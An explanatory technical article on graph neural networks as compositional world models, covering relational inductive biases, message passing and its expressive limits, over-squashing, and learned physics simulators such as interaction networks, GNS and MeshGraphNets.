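# Graph-structured neural networks as compositional world models, and the problem of learning the graph

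## Background: world models, built-in assumptions and new combinations of known parts

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often given the actions an agent might take. A graph network, a kind of neural network that can serve as a world model, represents a situation as a set of parts and the links between them, and applies the same learned rules to all of them. A model that has learned how the parts behave might also be able to predict new situations made of the same parts. The difficulty is that a person or a learning procedure has to determine what the parts are and which of them affect one another.

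*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. A functional definition is the most useful for comparing architectures because it leaves open what is inside the model. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) offers one, in which a world model predicts how the task-relevant aspects of an environment may evolve, given a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. A model can generate a plausible video of a robot arm and still not meet this definition, because it may not have captured what the arm's movements do.

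### Entities, relations and rules

In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) explain their framework with the example of rubber balls in a gravitational field, some of them connected by springs. Each ball is an entity, an element with attributes such as position, velocity and mass. Each spring is a relation, a link between two entities that can have its own attributes, such as stiffness. Battaglia and colleagues also count comparisons like "heavier than" as relations, but the relations that matter for predicting motion are those through which one entity may affect another. In a graph, the entities are the nodes and the relations are the edges. Gravity acts on the whole system, so it is a global attribute of the graph.

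A rule is a function that computes what follows from entities and relations. One rule might take the positions of two balls and the stiffness of the spring between them, and return a force. Another might take a ball's current state and the total force on it, and return its state a moment later. The same first function is used for every spring, and the same second function for every ball.

Suppose a model has trained on systems of three to five balls and must now predict eight balls in a ring. If it has learned the spring rule, only the arrangement is new to it, but if it has memorised how whole systems move, what it memorised will help very little. Combinatorial generalisation means predicting or behaving correctly on new combinations of known parts. The term does not cover new parts, such as a spring stretched far beyond any length in the training data or an elastic band in place of a spring.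 Sharing rules across the old parts does not guarantee correct predictions for these.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

Any number of recordings of moving balls is compatible with infinitely many functions. One of these functions computes force from how far a spring has stretched, while others match it at every recorded moment but differ from it everywhere else. The data alone cannot determine which function a learner should prefer. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one solution over another independently of the data it has observed. Fitting a straight line to scattered points involves such a bias, and so does penalising a network for large weights (the numbers adjusted during training). A network's architecture is another source of bias, and often the least visible one.

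A learner needs less data when its bias suits the problem, but an unsuitable bias can hurt its performance. For example, a learner that assumes only adjacent balls interact will do badly if a long spring connects the balls at the two ends of a row. Battaglia and colleagues use the term "relational inductive bias" for assumptions that constrain which entities interact and how, though they concede that this is not a precise, formal definition. They then compare the common neural network architectures by these assumptions.

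| Architecture | What counts as an entity | Which entities interact | Where the rule is reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | A unit (one number in a layer) | Every input unit with every output unit | Nowhere |
| Convolutional | A grid element, such as a pixel | Neighbours on the grid | At every position |
| Recurrent | A time step | Each step with the one before it | At every step |
| Graph network | A node | Nodes with an edge between them | Across all edges and across all nodes |

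A fully connected network would receive the balls as one long list of numbers, each with its own weights, so what it learns about the first ball in the list does not automatically carry over to the second. A convolutional network slides one small filter across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels matter most to each other and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A recurrent network applies the same function at each step of a sequence. This suits physics, since the outcome of a collision should not depend on when it happens.

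In all three designs, the engineer fixes the pattern of interaction when building the network. A graph network takes the pattern from its input, so it can use the same weights for a chain of balls and a ring. Leaving out an edge is as much an assumption as including one, because it rules out direct influence between two balls. Applying the same function to every edge also multiplies the training data. Battaglia and colleagues point out that a single scene of four balls, all connected by springs, supplies twelve examples for learning the interaction rule, because each ball receives a force from three others. This depends on the rule being the same everywhere. If some springs are stiffer than others, the edge attributes have to record the difference, or the shared function will learn an average that fits none of them.

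### The ordering argument

The clearest case for building in an assumption concerns order. Battaglia and colleagues consider the task of predicting the centre of mass of a solar system with n planets. The order of the planets does not affect the answer, but an ordinary network takes its input as an ordered list. There are n! ways to order n planets, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. That makes 6 orders for three planets, 40,320 for eight and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. In the worst case, the network has to learn each ordering as a separate problem.

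A symmetric function avoids this because its output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer et al., 2017) gives a general recipe for such functions: apply one function φ to each element, add up the results, and apply a second function ρ to the sum.

ρ( φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ) )

To compute the centre of mass, φ can return each planet's mass and its mass times its position. Adding these over all the planets gives two totals, and ρ divides the second by the first. The totals are the same whatever order the planets are in, so the network doesn't have to learn from training examples that order is irrelevant.

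Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculate how much data this saves in kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarities between a new case and the training examples. When the target ignores the order of m elements, building that fact into the method makes n training examples as informative as n × m! would otherwise be. They obtain the same factor for graphs with m nodes, and they prove that no method can achieve a better rate across the whole class of target functions. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, use their own bounds to show that the full gain may arrive only slowly as data accumulates, while a smaller gain, of order (m/2 + 1)!/2, can arrive much sooner. For 24 inputs, the smaller gain is a factor of roughly three billion,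 compared with 6 × 10²³ for the full gain. These results show that the ordering problem is real, but they don't measure how much data a trained graph network saves, because neural networks behave like kernel methods only in certain regimes.

Ignoring the order of the objects is also not enough for most predictions. To predict where each planet will be in a week, a model has to account for how the planets pull on one another. It can apply one shared function to every pair of planets to compute a pull, add up the pulls on each planet, and pass each total to a second shared function that updates the planet's state. If the planets have moons, one might neglect the pulls between moons of different planets, so that the sums include only some of the pairs. Those pairs define a graph. A sum can have any number of terms, so functions trained on eight planets can also run on nine. Whether their predictions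 are right depends on whether the pairwise function has learned the pull itself or only something that happened to work for eight.

### From mental models to the dispute over neural networks

The idea that prediction works by copying the structure of a process is much older than graph networks. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought translates external events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. He compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but reproduces the water level at a given place by combining oscillations in the same way. Craik held that a model has the same "relation-structure" as the thing it models, and that an organism with a small-scale model of the world in its head can try out alternatives there without suffering the consequences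 of each. He suggested that such models are possible because physical reality seems to consist of a few basic types of unit, whose properties determine much of what happens in complicated cases. This comes close to an argument for shared rules. He also noted that every working model is an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere.

In the 1980s, researchers began to dispute whether neural networks can have this kind of structure. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know one of these sentences without the other, but someone who speaks the language could not. They argued that thought is systematic because both thoughts consist of the same parts and each part contributes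 about the same meaning wherever it occurs, which is the principle of compositionality. The networks of the time could not explain systematicity this way, since having a unit that stands for one whole thought does not determine which other thoughts a network can represent. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically, but they held that such a network would merely be implementing a symbolic system.

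The argument continues. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claim to have met the challenge through training. They trained a standard transformer, the architecture behind large language models, on a stream of small artificial languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the trained model on 100 new strings from the same test grammar. It interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 correctly under none. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, because the rules in its training had produced between two and eight discs. Versions of the model trained without rules of length four could not reliably learn those either, even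 though their training included shorter and longer rules. These are poor results for a claim of systematicity, but Goodale and Mascarenhas did not run the new tests on people, so how far the model departs from human behaviour remains open.

Another view is that structure matters less than data. The Shanghai team holds that, for a fixed architecture and computing budget, the diversity of the training data limits how well a system can generalise. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) partly supports this view. In controlled experiments on images, accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on combinations of concepts that were missing from the training data. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but a wider variety of combinations helped. Variety can apparently replace a built-in assumption to some extent. However, the number of possible combinations grows very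 quickly, and a model with the right assumption needs to see far fewer of them.

### The 2018 thesis, and what it left open

Battaglia and colleagues took up the question thirty years after Fodor and Pylyshyn. They argue that artificial intelligence should make combinatorial generalisation a top priority, and that structured representations and computations are the key to it. They reject the choice between engineering a system by hand and learning everything from raw data. In a graph network, the structure consists of nodes, edges and shared functions, and training determines what those functions compute. This partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection. The function for a spring takes one ball as sender and another as receiver, so a network that can compute the pull of ball A on ball B can also, by construction, compute the pull of B on A.

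It can do so only once it has the graph. Battaglia and colleagues wrote that there was as yet "no single method which can reliably extract discrete entities from sensory data". They also called it an open question how to induce a sparse graph, in which most pairs of nodes have no edge. The usual way to avoid both problems was to treat each image patch or word as a node and connect every node to every other. But an image patch is not an object, and the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. A thousand balls have 999,000 possible directed edges, whereas a chain of a thousand balls needs only 1,998.

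Finding the nodes and finding the edges are different tasks. In a film of the balls where the springs are too thin to see, finding the nodes means grouping pixels into balls, keeping each ball in the same node from frame to frame, and inferring attributes, such as mass, that no single frame shows. Many methods give each object its own vector, called a "slot". Finding the edges means inferring from the motion which balls are connected by springs. This can be ambiguous, because two balls that swing together may share a spring or may both hang from a third. Tracking every ball perfectly does not by itself identify the springs. A complete list of the springs is also not enough if the network has merged two balls into one node, because no edge between nodes can then represent the spring that connects them.

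## How a graph network computes with entities, relations and shared rules

Suppose someone has already found the balls in the film and listed the springs between them. A graph network takes that list as input and predicts where the balls will go.

### The graph and the block

In the framework of Battaglia and colleagues, a graph is a triple (u, V, E). V is the set of nodes, each with a vector of attributes vᵢ, and E is the set of edges. Each edge has attributes eₖ and runs from a sender node to a receiver node. A spring pulls on the balls at both of its ends, so it needs two edges, one in each direction. The global attribute u can hold gravity and the length of the time step.

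The basic unit of computation is the graph network block. It takes in a graph and returns one with the same nodes and edges but new attributes. Three update functions, written φ, compute the new attributes of edges, nodes and the whole graph. Three aggregation functions, written ρ, each reduce a set of vectors to a single vector. The block applies them in six steps, where vᵣ and vₛ are the receiver and sender of an edge:

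| Step | Computation | With balls and springs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e′ₖ = φᵉ(eₖ, vᵣ, vₛ, u), for each edge | The force along each edge |
| 2 | ē′ᵢ = ρᵉᵛ(all e′ₖ that end at node i) | The total force on each ball |
| 3 | v′ᵢ = φᵛ(ē′ᵢ, vᵢ, u), for each node | Each ball's new velocity and position |
| 4 | ē′ = ρᵉᵘ(all e′ₖ) | The sum of all forces, which should be zero |
| 5 | v̄′ = ρᵛᵘ(all v′ᵢ) | The total kinetic energy |
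| 6 | u′ = φᵘ(ē′, v̄′, u), once | An updated record for the whole system |

In a typical implementation, each φ is a small neural network that receives its arguments joined into one long vector, and each ρ is a sum. Training adjusts only the weights inside the φ functions. A designer can also leave out parts of the block, as Deep Sets does with the edge steps. The new node attributes are the output for predicting motion, and u′ is the output for predicting a molecule's energy.

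### Three balls, then four

Take three balls of mass 1, at rest at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. Springs of natural length 1 and stiffness 1 join neighbouring balls. A trained network would have to learn φᵉ and φᵛ from examples, but writing them by hand makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

- φᵉ: force on the receiver = stiffness × (distance − natural length), directed towards the sender.
- φᵛ: new velocity = old velocity + time step × force ÷ mass, and new position = old position + time step × new velocity.

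The first spring is at its natural length, so it exerts no force. The second has stretched to length 2, so it pulls the middle ball to the right with force 1 and the last ball to the left with force 1. The total forces on the three balls are 0, +1 and −1. With a time step of 0.1, the new velocities are 0, 0.1 and −0.1, and the new positions are 0, 1.01 and 2.99.

Now add a fourth ball at position 5 and join it to the third with the same kind of spring.

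| Ball | Start | Force (three balls) | New position | Force (four balls) | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 1.01 | +1 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2.99 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | – | – | −1 | 4.99 |

The same two functions produce both sets of predictions without retraining. A fully connected network built for three positions would have no input for the fourth. The example is an easy one, though, because the new spring has length 2, which already occurred in the three-ball chain. If the fourth ball had started at position 9, its spring would have had length 6, and a learned φᵉ might have predicted the wrong force.

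### Why aggregation must ignore order

The third ball in the longer chain receives two forces, where it previously received one, so the aggregation function ρ has to accept any number of inputs. It also has to be symmetric, like the sums over planets, because otherwise the order in which a computer stores the forces could change the balls' predicted motion.

A graph network can combine information from neighbours with a sum, mean or maximum, but each keeps different information. If two identical springs each pull a ball to the right with force 1, the total force is 2, while the mean and the maximum are both 1. More generally, neither a mean nor a maximum can distinguish neighbours {a, b} from neighbours {a, a, b, b} (*Geometric Deep Learning*, 2021). *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that a sum can keep all the information about which neighbours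 occur and how often, if a suitable function transforms each neighbour first. The proof assumes countably many possible attributes and a limit on the number of neighbours.

Summarising a whole graph in one vector is harder, and the best method depends on the question. *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on 16 properties, such as whether every node has exactly one outgoing edge. No method was best on every property. Methods that weight nodes by attention generalised well, while a method that also uses products of node features better distinguished graphs that differed by only one or two edges.

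### Rounds of message passing

One application of the block carries an effect across one edge. In the first step, the fourth ball changes the force on the third, but the second ball moves exactly as before. In the second step, the force on the second ball is 0.98, compared with 0.97 in the three-ball chain, because the third ball is now in a slightly different place. The force on the first ball differs only from the third step, when it is 0.0297 instead of 0.0296.

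In message passing generally, each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbours and updates itself. After m rounds, a node's attributes can depend only on nodes at most m edges, or "hops", away. If the answer depends on more distant nodes, the network cannot produce it, however long it trains. The global attribute is an exception because it collects information from every node in one round and can pass it to every node in the next, but everything passed this way has to fit into one vector.

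In the example, each round is also one step of time, but in the common "encode-process-decode" design a time step usually takes several rounds. An encoder first turns the attributes of the input graph into longer internal vectors. A core block then runs M times, often with the same weights each time, and a decoder turns the result into a prediction such as each ball's next position. With M = 10, an effect can cross ten springs within one predicted time step. The design also suits problems that do not involve time. Battaglia and colleagues released a demonstration in which a graph network marks the shortest path between two nodes and refines its answer each round.

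### Self-attention as message passing on a complete graph

A transformer normally receives no graph. Its input is a collection of tokens, which are vectors that represent words, image patches or other items. Self-attention updates each token with information from all of them. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) shows that this operation is message passing on a complete graph, in which every token has an edge to every token.

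The algebra is short. Let hᵢ be the vector of token i, and let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be learned matrices (the "query", "key" and "value" matrices). For each sender j and receiver i, define

aᵢⱼ = exp(W₁hᵢ · W₂hⱼ)  and  bⱼ = W₃hⱼ

where the dot is the ordinary product of two vectors that yields one number. Self-attention computes a weighted average for each token,

zᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ bⱼ) ÷ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ)

and the transformer then sets h′ᵢ = f(hᵢ + zᵢ), where f rescales the vector and passes it through a small neural network. To write this as a graph network block, let φᵉ return the pair (aᵢⱼ, bⱼ), let ρᵉᵛ be the weighted average, and let φᵛ be f. The same functions serve all tokens, and the sums over j ignore order. (This is why transformers for text add information about each word's position.) Practical transformers also divide the product inside the exponential by a constant and run several such averages, or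 "heads", side by side, which works like having several types of edge.

The weight of the edge from j to i is aᵢⱼ divided by the sum of the a values for all of i's senders. This weight is soft, meaning it can take any value between 0 and 1, and it depends on the tokens' current contents. If a token's products with three senders are 0, 0 and 2, the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. Adding a fourth sender whose product is also 2 reduces the third sender's weight to about 0.44. In the chain of balls, by contrast, adding the fourth ball did not change the force between the second and third.

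In a sparse graph, two nodes with no edge between them also have exactly zero direct influence on each other from the start, whereas a transformer has to learn from data to make a weight very small. Restricting the sums over j to a node's neighbours in the same formula gives a graph attention network, so the two designs differ only in the supplied graph.

Connecting everything also takes more memory and time, although Joshi points out that current processors multiply large, dense matrices so efficiently that transformers are often faster in practice than sparse message passing. This advantage disappears for very large graphs. Half a million nodes have 250 billion ordered pairs, and storing one four-byte number for each would take a terabyte. De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong (2026), in *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers*, keep only the k highest-scoring senders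 for each receiver and never store the full table. Their method handled graphs of more than 500,000 nodes on a single graphics processor and ran up to ten times faster than full attention. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of nodes, but its computation still grows with the square of that number because it scores every pair.

### Graphs that message passing cannot tell apart

Two nodes with the same attributes and the same surroundings always receive the same updates. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) contains a standard example of the problem this causes, which compares a ring of six nodes with a pair of separate triangles. Suppose the nodes in both graphs are balls with identical attributes. Every ball has two neighbours, so in the first round every ball receives the same two messages and ends up with the same new attributes. The same happens in every later round.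 The network therefore cannot distinguish the ring from the pair of triangles. It also cannot count triangles, since its output is the same for a graph with two and a graph with none.

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, a 1968 procedure for checking whether two graphs differ, has the same limitation. It starts by giving all nodes the same colour, or colours that reflect their attributes. In each round, a node's new colour depends on its old colour and on how many neighbours it has of each colour. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. Xu and colleagues prove that message passing cannot distinguish two graphs that the test cannot distinguish. They also prove that message passing can match the test if its functions never map different inputs to the same output. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) stresses that more rounds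 do not remove the limit, because it comes from the architecture and not from its depth.

How much this limit matters depends on the problem. *word2vec, node2vec, graph2vec, X2vec* (2020) reports that the test distinguishes almost all graphs, in a precise probabilistic sense. Moving objects are also rarely identical in every attribute. If the network receives the positions of six balls in different places, their colours differ from the start and the example no longer works. The limit matters more for molecules, where atoms of the same element can start out identical and a chemical property may depend on the number of rings.

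Researchers have found several ways around it:

- **Supply the missing facts.** One can give each edge the number of triangles it belongs to, an option covered in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026). The number is 1 for every edge in the triangles and 0 for every edge in the ring.
- **Collect from small subgraphs.** *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) replaces the single neighbour with a template, such as a triangle, and aggregates over all the places where the template fits.
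- **Update groups of nodes.** Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2021), in *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, describe a stronger family of tests, called k-WL, that colour groups of k nodes, together with the networks built on them. A graph of 100 nodes has a million ordered groups of three, so the cost rises quickly.

Switching to a transformer does not by itself let a network tell more graphs apart. De Schouwer and colleagues prove that when all nodes and edges have identical features, the widely used GraphGPS family of graph transformers cannot separate more graphs than the basic test. Their extra power comes from positional encodings, additional inputs that describe where a node lies in the graph. A message-passing network could use the same inputs.

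von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, compare many of these remedies on 400 pairs of graphs that the basic test cannot separate. Ordinary message passing would score zero.

| Method | What it adds | Pairs separated, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Attention with distances between nodes | 79 |
| PPGN | Updates for pairs of nodes | 233 |
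| GSN | Counts of small subgraphs | 254 |
| 3-WL test | Colours for groups of three (not a neural network) | 270 |
| I²-GNN | Message passing within subgraphs | 281 |
| Four graph invariants | Numbers such as the graph's radius | 292 |

PPGN can in principle match the 3-WL test, but the trained network distinguished 37 fewer pairs of graphs. A proof of expressive power shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The best neural network in the table also did worse than four numbers calculated without any learning. On 26 ordinary datasets, von Moos and colleagues found that simple models were often competitive with message passing and transformers, so the ability to separate difficult graphs is a poor guide to performance on most tasks.

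### Information lost on the way

Message passing can also fail on graphs it can tell apart, when information from many distant nodes has to pass through a few nearby ones. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, named this problem over-squashing. In their test, each leaf of a binary tree has a letter and a number, the root has a number, and the network has to output at the root the letter of the leaf with the matching number. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, and all their information has to reach the root through two nodes. At that depth, one common type of network got only 70% of its training examples right. At depth 5, none of the four types they tested could fit the training data perfectly. The networks had enough rounds to reach the leaves and were trained on the examples tens of thousands of times, so neither distance in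 hops nor a shortage of data explains the failure.

To fix this, they connected all nodes to one another in the last round only. This reduced the error of existing models by 42% on a set of about 130,000 small molecules, without further tuning.

In *Short-Range Oversquashing*, Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025) use a smaller example to separate the effect of a bottleneck from that of distance. They connect n source nodes to one central node, and the central node to n targets. Each target must receive the label of its own source. Two rounds of message passing suffice in principle, so the distance is short, but every label must pass through the central node. They prove that the number of values this node must hold grows in proportion to n log n. Most message-passing networks did worse as n increased, while a transformer that ignored the edges reached 100% accuracy every time. Adding central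 nodes did not help because they all receive the same messages and so hold the same vector.

However, the proof does not fully explain the failures. For 200 sources and 32-bit numbers, the lower bound is about 21 values per vector, but the networks struggled even with vectors of 1,024 values. Mishayev and colleagues suspect that the harder part is learning to pack so many messages into one vector without distorting them.

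The other cause is weak sensitivity, meaning that a small change at one node barely alters the result at a distant one. This leaves little signal for training. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) defines over-squashing as this rapid decay of influence with distance. Influence should sometimes decay, as in the chain of balls, where the fourth ball altered the force on the second by 0.01 and the force on the first by only 0.0001. But if rigid rods joined the balls, a push at one end would move the other end almost at once, and a network in which influence faded over distance would predict the motion incorrectly.

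Rewiring adds shortcut edges to the graph. *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (2026) selects them with a measure from electrical circuits that accounts for every route between two nodes. The drawback for a world model is that the added edges do not correspond to relations in the scene.

Rewiring may also be unnecessary. In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) tested three rewiring methods on standard classification benchmarks and found no consistent benefit. The best accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.9% on a set of proteins but fell from 60.6% to 58.4% on a set of enzymes. They argue that the relevant information usually lies within a few hops. Their results on over-smoothing, the tendency of node vectors to become alike after many rounds, are consistent with this. On a network of scientific papers, a basic model's accuracy fell from 77.1% with two rounds to 31.9% with sixteen. A model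 that mixes each node's original attributes back in at every round still reached 76.3% with 64 rounds, but it did equally well with two. These results are good evidence about classifying papers and proteins, but weaker evidence about physical prediction, where the distance that matters depends on how stiff the connections are and how long each time step is.

### Relations among three or more entities

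An edge joins two nodes, but some relations involve more. Suppose three balls are connected by a stiff hinge at the middle one, which resists bending. The force on each ball depends on the angle formed by all three, and in general it can't be written as a sum of separate functions of the pairs. A graph network can handle this in two rounds of message passing. In the first, the middle ball collects its neighbours' positions and updates its attributes to include the angle. In the second, it passes the angle back to them. If several hinges meet at one ball, its vector has to hold separate information about each. A cleaner solution is to make each hinge a node, with edges to the three balls it affects.

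Battaglia and colleagues note that φᵉ can also be replaced with a function of three nodes, which turns the graph into a hypergraph, where an edge can join any number of nodes. *Transformers Generalize DeepSets and Can be Extended to Graphs and Hypergraphs* (2021) extends self-attention to such edges, with computation that grows linearly with the number of edges in the input. This is practical when the edges are supplied. A learner that had to find three-node edges among a thousand nodes would face about 166 million possible groups, compared with roughly half a million possible pairs.

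## Predicting physical systems when the graph is supplied

If people supply the graph, training only has to find the shared functions. Researchers at DeepMind tested this approach in a series of simulators of systems ranging from six orbiting bodies in 2016 to the global atmosphere in 2022. The edges came from either an explicit list or a hand-written rule.

### Transfer to smaller and larger systems

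*Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) uses an early graph network, the interaction network, which applies one shared function to every relation and another to every object. The network predicts each object's velocity one millisecond ahead. A conventional physics engine produced the training data for three two-dimensional worlds: bodies that attract one another by gravity, balls that bounce in a box, and strings of masses and springs that fall onto a fixed disc.

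The network received each object's position, velocity, mass and shape, along with the relations. In the first two worlds, the relations connected every pair of objects. In the third, springs connected neighbouring masses, and each mass also had a contact relation with the disc.

For six bodies under gravity, the interaction network's mean squared error in velocity was 0.25. Assuming constant velocity gave an error of 82, and an ordinary network that received the same information as one long list gave 79. The bouncing balls are a more revealing test because all of the constant-velocity error (0.074) comes from collisions. A ball touches something in fewer than 1% of time steps and otherwise keeps its velocity. The interaction network reduced the error to 0.0020, which required learning a good deal about collisions.

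They then ran the trained networks on systems of other sizes and compared them with networks trained at those sizes:

| World | Objects in training | Objects in test | Error of transferred network | Error of network trained at test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 6 | 3 | 0.052 | 0.21 |
| Gravity | 6 | 12 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Balls | 6 | 3 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| Balls | 6 | 9 | 0.0040 | 0.0019 |
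| String | 15 | 5 | 0.00052 | 0.0030 |
| String | 15 | 30 | 0.00074 | 0.00066 |

On smaller systems, the transferred networks did as well as the specialised ones or much better. A likely reason is that a scene with six bodies contains 30 directed relations to learn from, while a scene with three contains only 6. On larger systems, their errors were 1.1 to 2.1 times those of the specialised networks. The error for twelve bodies was much higher than the 0.25 for six, mostly because the problem is harder, since training on twelve bodies removed only a third of the error.

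*Graph networks as learnable physics engines for inference and control* (2018) applied the same idea to robots. The graph comes from the robot's design, with bodies as nodes and joints as edges.

### One step of a particle simulator

Water has no joints or springs to list. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, represented water, sand and a sticky material they call "goop" as thousands of particles, and used distance to decide which of them interact. In their standard two-dimensional scenes, where the container is about 1 unit wide, their Graph Network-based Simulator (GNS) repeats the following steps:

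1. **Build the edges.** Connect all particles closer together than 0.015, which gives each one roughly 10 to 20 neighbours.
2. **Encode.** One small network turns each particle's last five velocities and its material type into a vector of 128 numbers. Another does the same for the displacement and distance along each edge.
3. **Pass messages.** Run ten rounds of message passing, each with its own weights.
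4. **Decode.** Turn each particle's final vector into an acceleration.
5. **Integrate.** Add the acceleration to the velocity, then add the new velocity to the position (one time step counts as one unit of time).
6. **Rebuild the edges** from the new positions, and start again.

Two drops of water that start far apart therefore have no edges between them until they meet. Within one time step, an effect can travel at most ten edges, or 0.15 of the container's width. The network doesn't receive absolute positions, so it cannot learn a rule that holds only in one corner of the container. When Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues gave it absolute positions instead of relative ones, its errors rose.

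In their most demanding test, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model on about 2,500 water particles flowing over a few ramps, then ran it in a scene with 32 times the area for eight times as many steps. The larger scene eventually had 85,000 particles flowing over a complicated arrangement of slides. This is a fairly pure case of combinatorial generalisation, because each particle still interacts with a few nearby ones. But the evidence is mostly visual. For an intermediate test with 28,000 particles, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues describe the predicted flow as visually similar to the original simulator's, which is weaker evidence than an error score.

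They also varied the friction of a granular material, so that it behaved like anything from a liquid to gravel, and left a middle range of friction values out of training. Errors in that range were only slightly higher. But the test required only interpolation between familiar values, so it provides little evidence about friction outside the training range. GNS ran at about the speed of the simulators that had produced its training data, so it saved little time.

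### How errors accumulate

A simulator produces a long prediction, or rollout, by taking its own output as the next input. For water, the typical error in a coordinate was about 0.00005 of the container's width after one step, but 0.13 when averaged over rollouts of 1,000 steps. Over shorter rollouts, the average was 0.05 for sand and 0.04 for goop, which flow less freely. This measure is strict for fluids, because the error increases if two water particles swap places, even though the water looks the same.

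Part of the growth in error is unavoidable, because small differences become large in a chaotic system. The rest comes from a mismatch between training and use. After a few steps, the model may have placed two water particles closer together than they ever were in the training data. It has not learned what follows such a state, so it may make a larger error, which leads to a state even further from the training data.

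Adding noise during training counters this by training the model to correct slightly wrong inputs. *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A point at position 2 should move to 3, so the correct change is 1. If noise shifts the input to 2.1, the training target becomes 0.9, so that the point still ends up at 3.

When a model predicts accelerations, the correction can fix the position or the velocity, but not both. Suppose the point was at 1.4 one step earlier, so its velocity is 0.6 and should become 1. The same noise makes its velocity appear to be 0.7. An acceleration of 0.2 would bring it to the right position with a velocity of 0.9, while 0.3 would give the right velocity but put it at 3.1 instead of 3. GNS corrects the velocity. For cloth, Pfaff and colleagues found that a compromise weighted towards the velocity worked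 best.

In GNS, a moderate amount of noise gave the best rollouts, although more noise made single-step predictions worse. Single-step accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between world models meant for long predictions.

Another option is to train on several steps at once, but Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues warn that this can reward shortcuts. For example, a model trained on a frictionless pendulum that always starts at rest could store the starting position in the last decimal places of its predictions, then set the velocity to zero whenever the pendulum returned there. Its long rollouts would improve, but it would fail on a pendulum that started with a push.

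### When distance is the wrong rule

Two points on a folded flag can be close in space but far apart along the cloth. A graph based only on distance connects them as if they were neighbours on the cloth, and it doesn't encode the cloth's unstretched shape. When Pfaff and colleagues trained GNS on a flag, its rollouts became unstable.

Their own model, MeshGraphNets, has two kinds of edges. Mesh edges come from the triangular mesh that engineers use to divide up a surface, and they record the current and original displacements between neighbouring points. World edges connect points that are close in space but not neighbours on the mesh, which lets the model predict collisions. Both kinds matter. Without world edges, the error rose by 51% for a flag in the wind and by 92% for cloth touching a sphere, because only world edges connected the cloth to the sphere.

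On one graphics processor, MeshGraphNets ran 11 to 290 times faster than the conventional solvers did on an eight-core workstation. When both ran on the workstation, it was 4 to 22 times faster. The model also generalized to conditions moderately outside its training range. For air flowing around a wing, it was trained on angles up to 25 degrees and speeds up to 0.7 times the speed of sound. Its error rose from 11.5 to 12.4 at angles up to 35 degrees, and to 13.1 at speeds between 0.7 and 0.9 times the speed of sound.

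Pfaff and colleagues also trained a model on rectangular flags and tested it on fish-shaped flags and a tasselled windsock. The windsock's mesh had about 20,000 nodes, roughly ten times as many as in training. Errors on the new shapes were slightly higher than on rectangular flags over the first 50 steps. Over full rollouts, error grew with system size, which Pfaff and colleagues attribute to the chaotic motion of cloth.

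### Rigid contact, stiffness and long-range forces

Distance-based edges can also miss contacts between rigid objects. A cube's mesh needs only eight nodes, one at each corner, so a ball that lands in the middle of a large face may be too far from every node to get an edge. Adding nodes across the face can fix this, but it makes the graph larger. *Learning Particle Dynamics Subject to Rigid Body Manipulations Using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites two other remedies: simulators that connect the faces of objects instead of their nodes, and simulators that represent a shape by a function from which one can calculate the distance to its surface.

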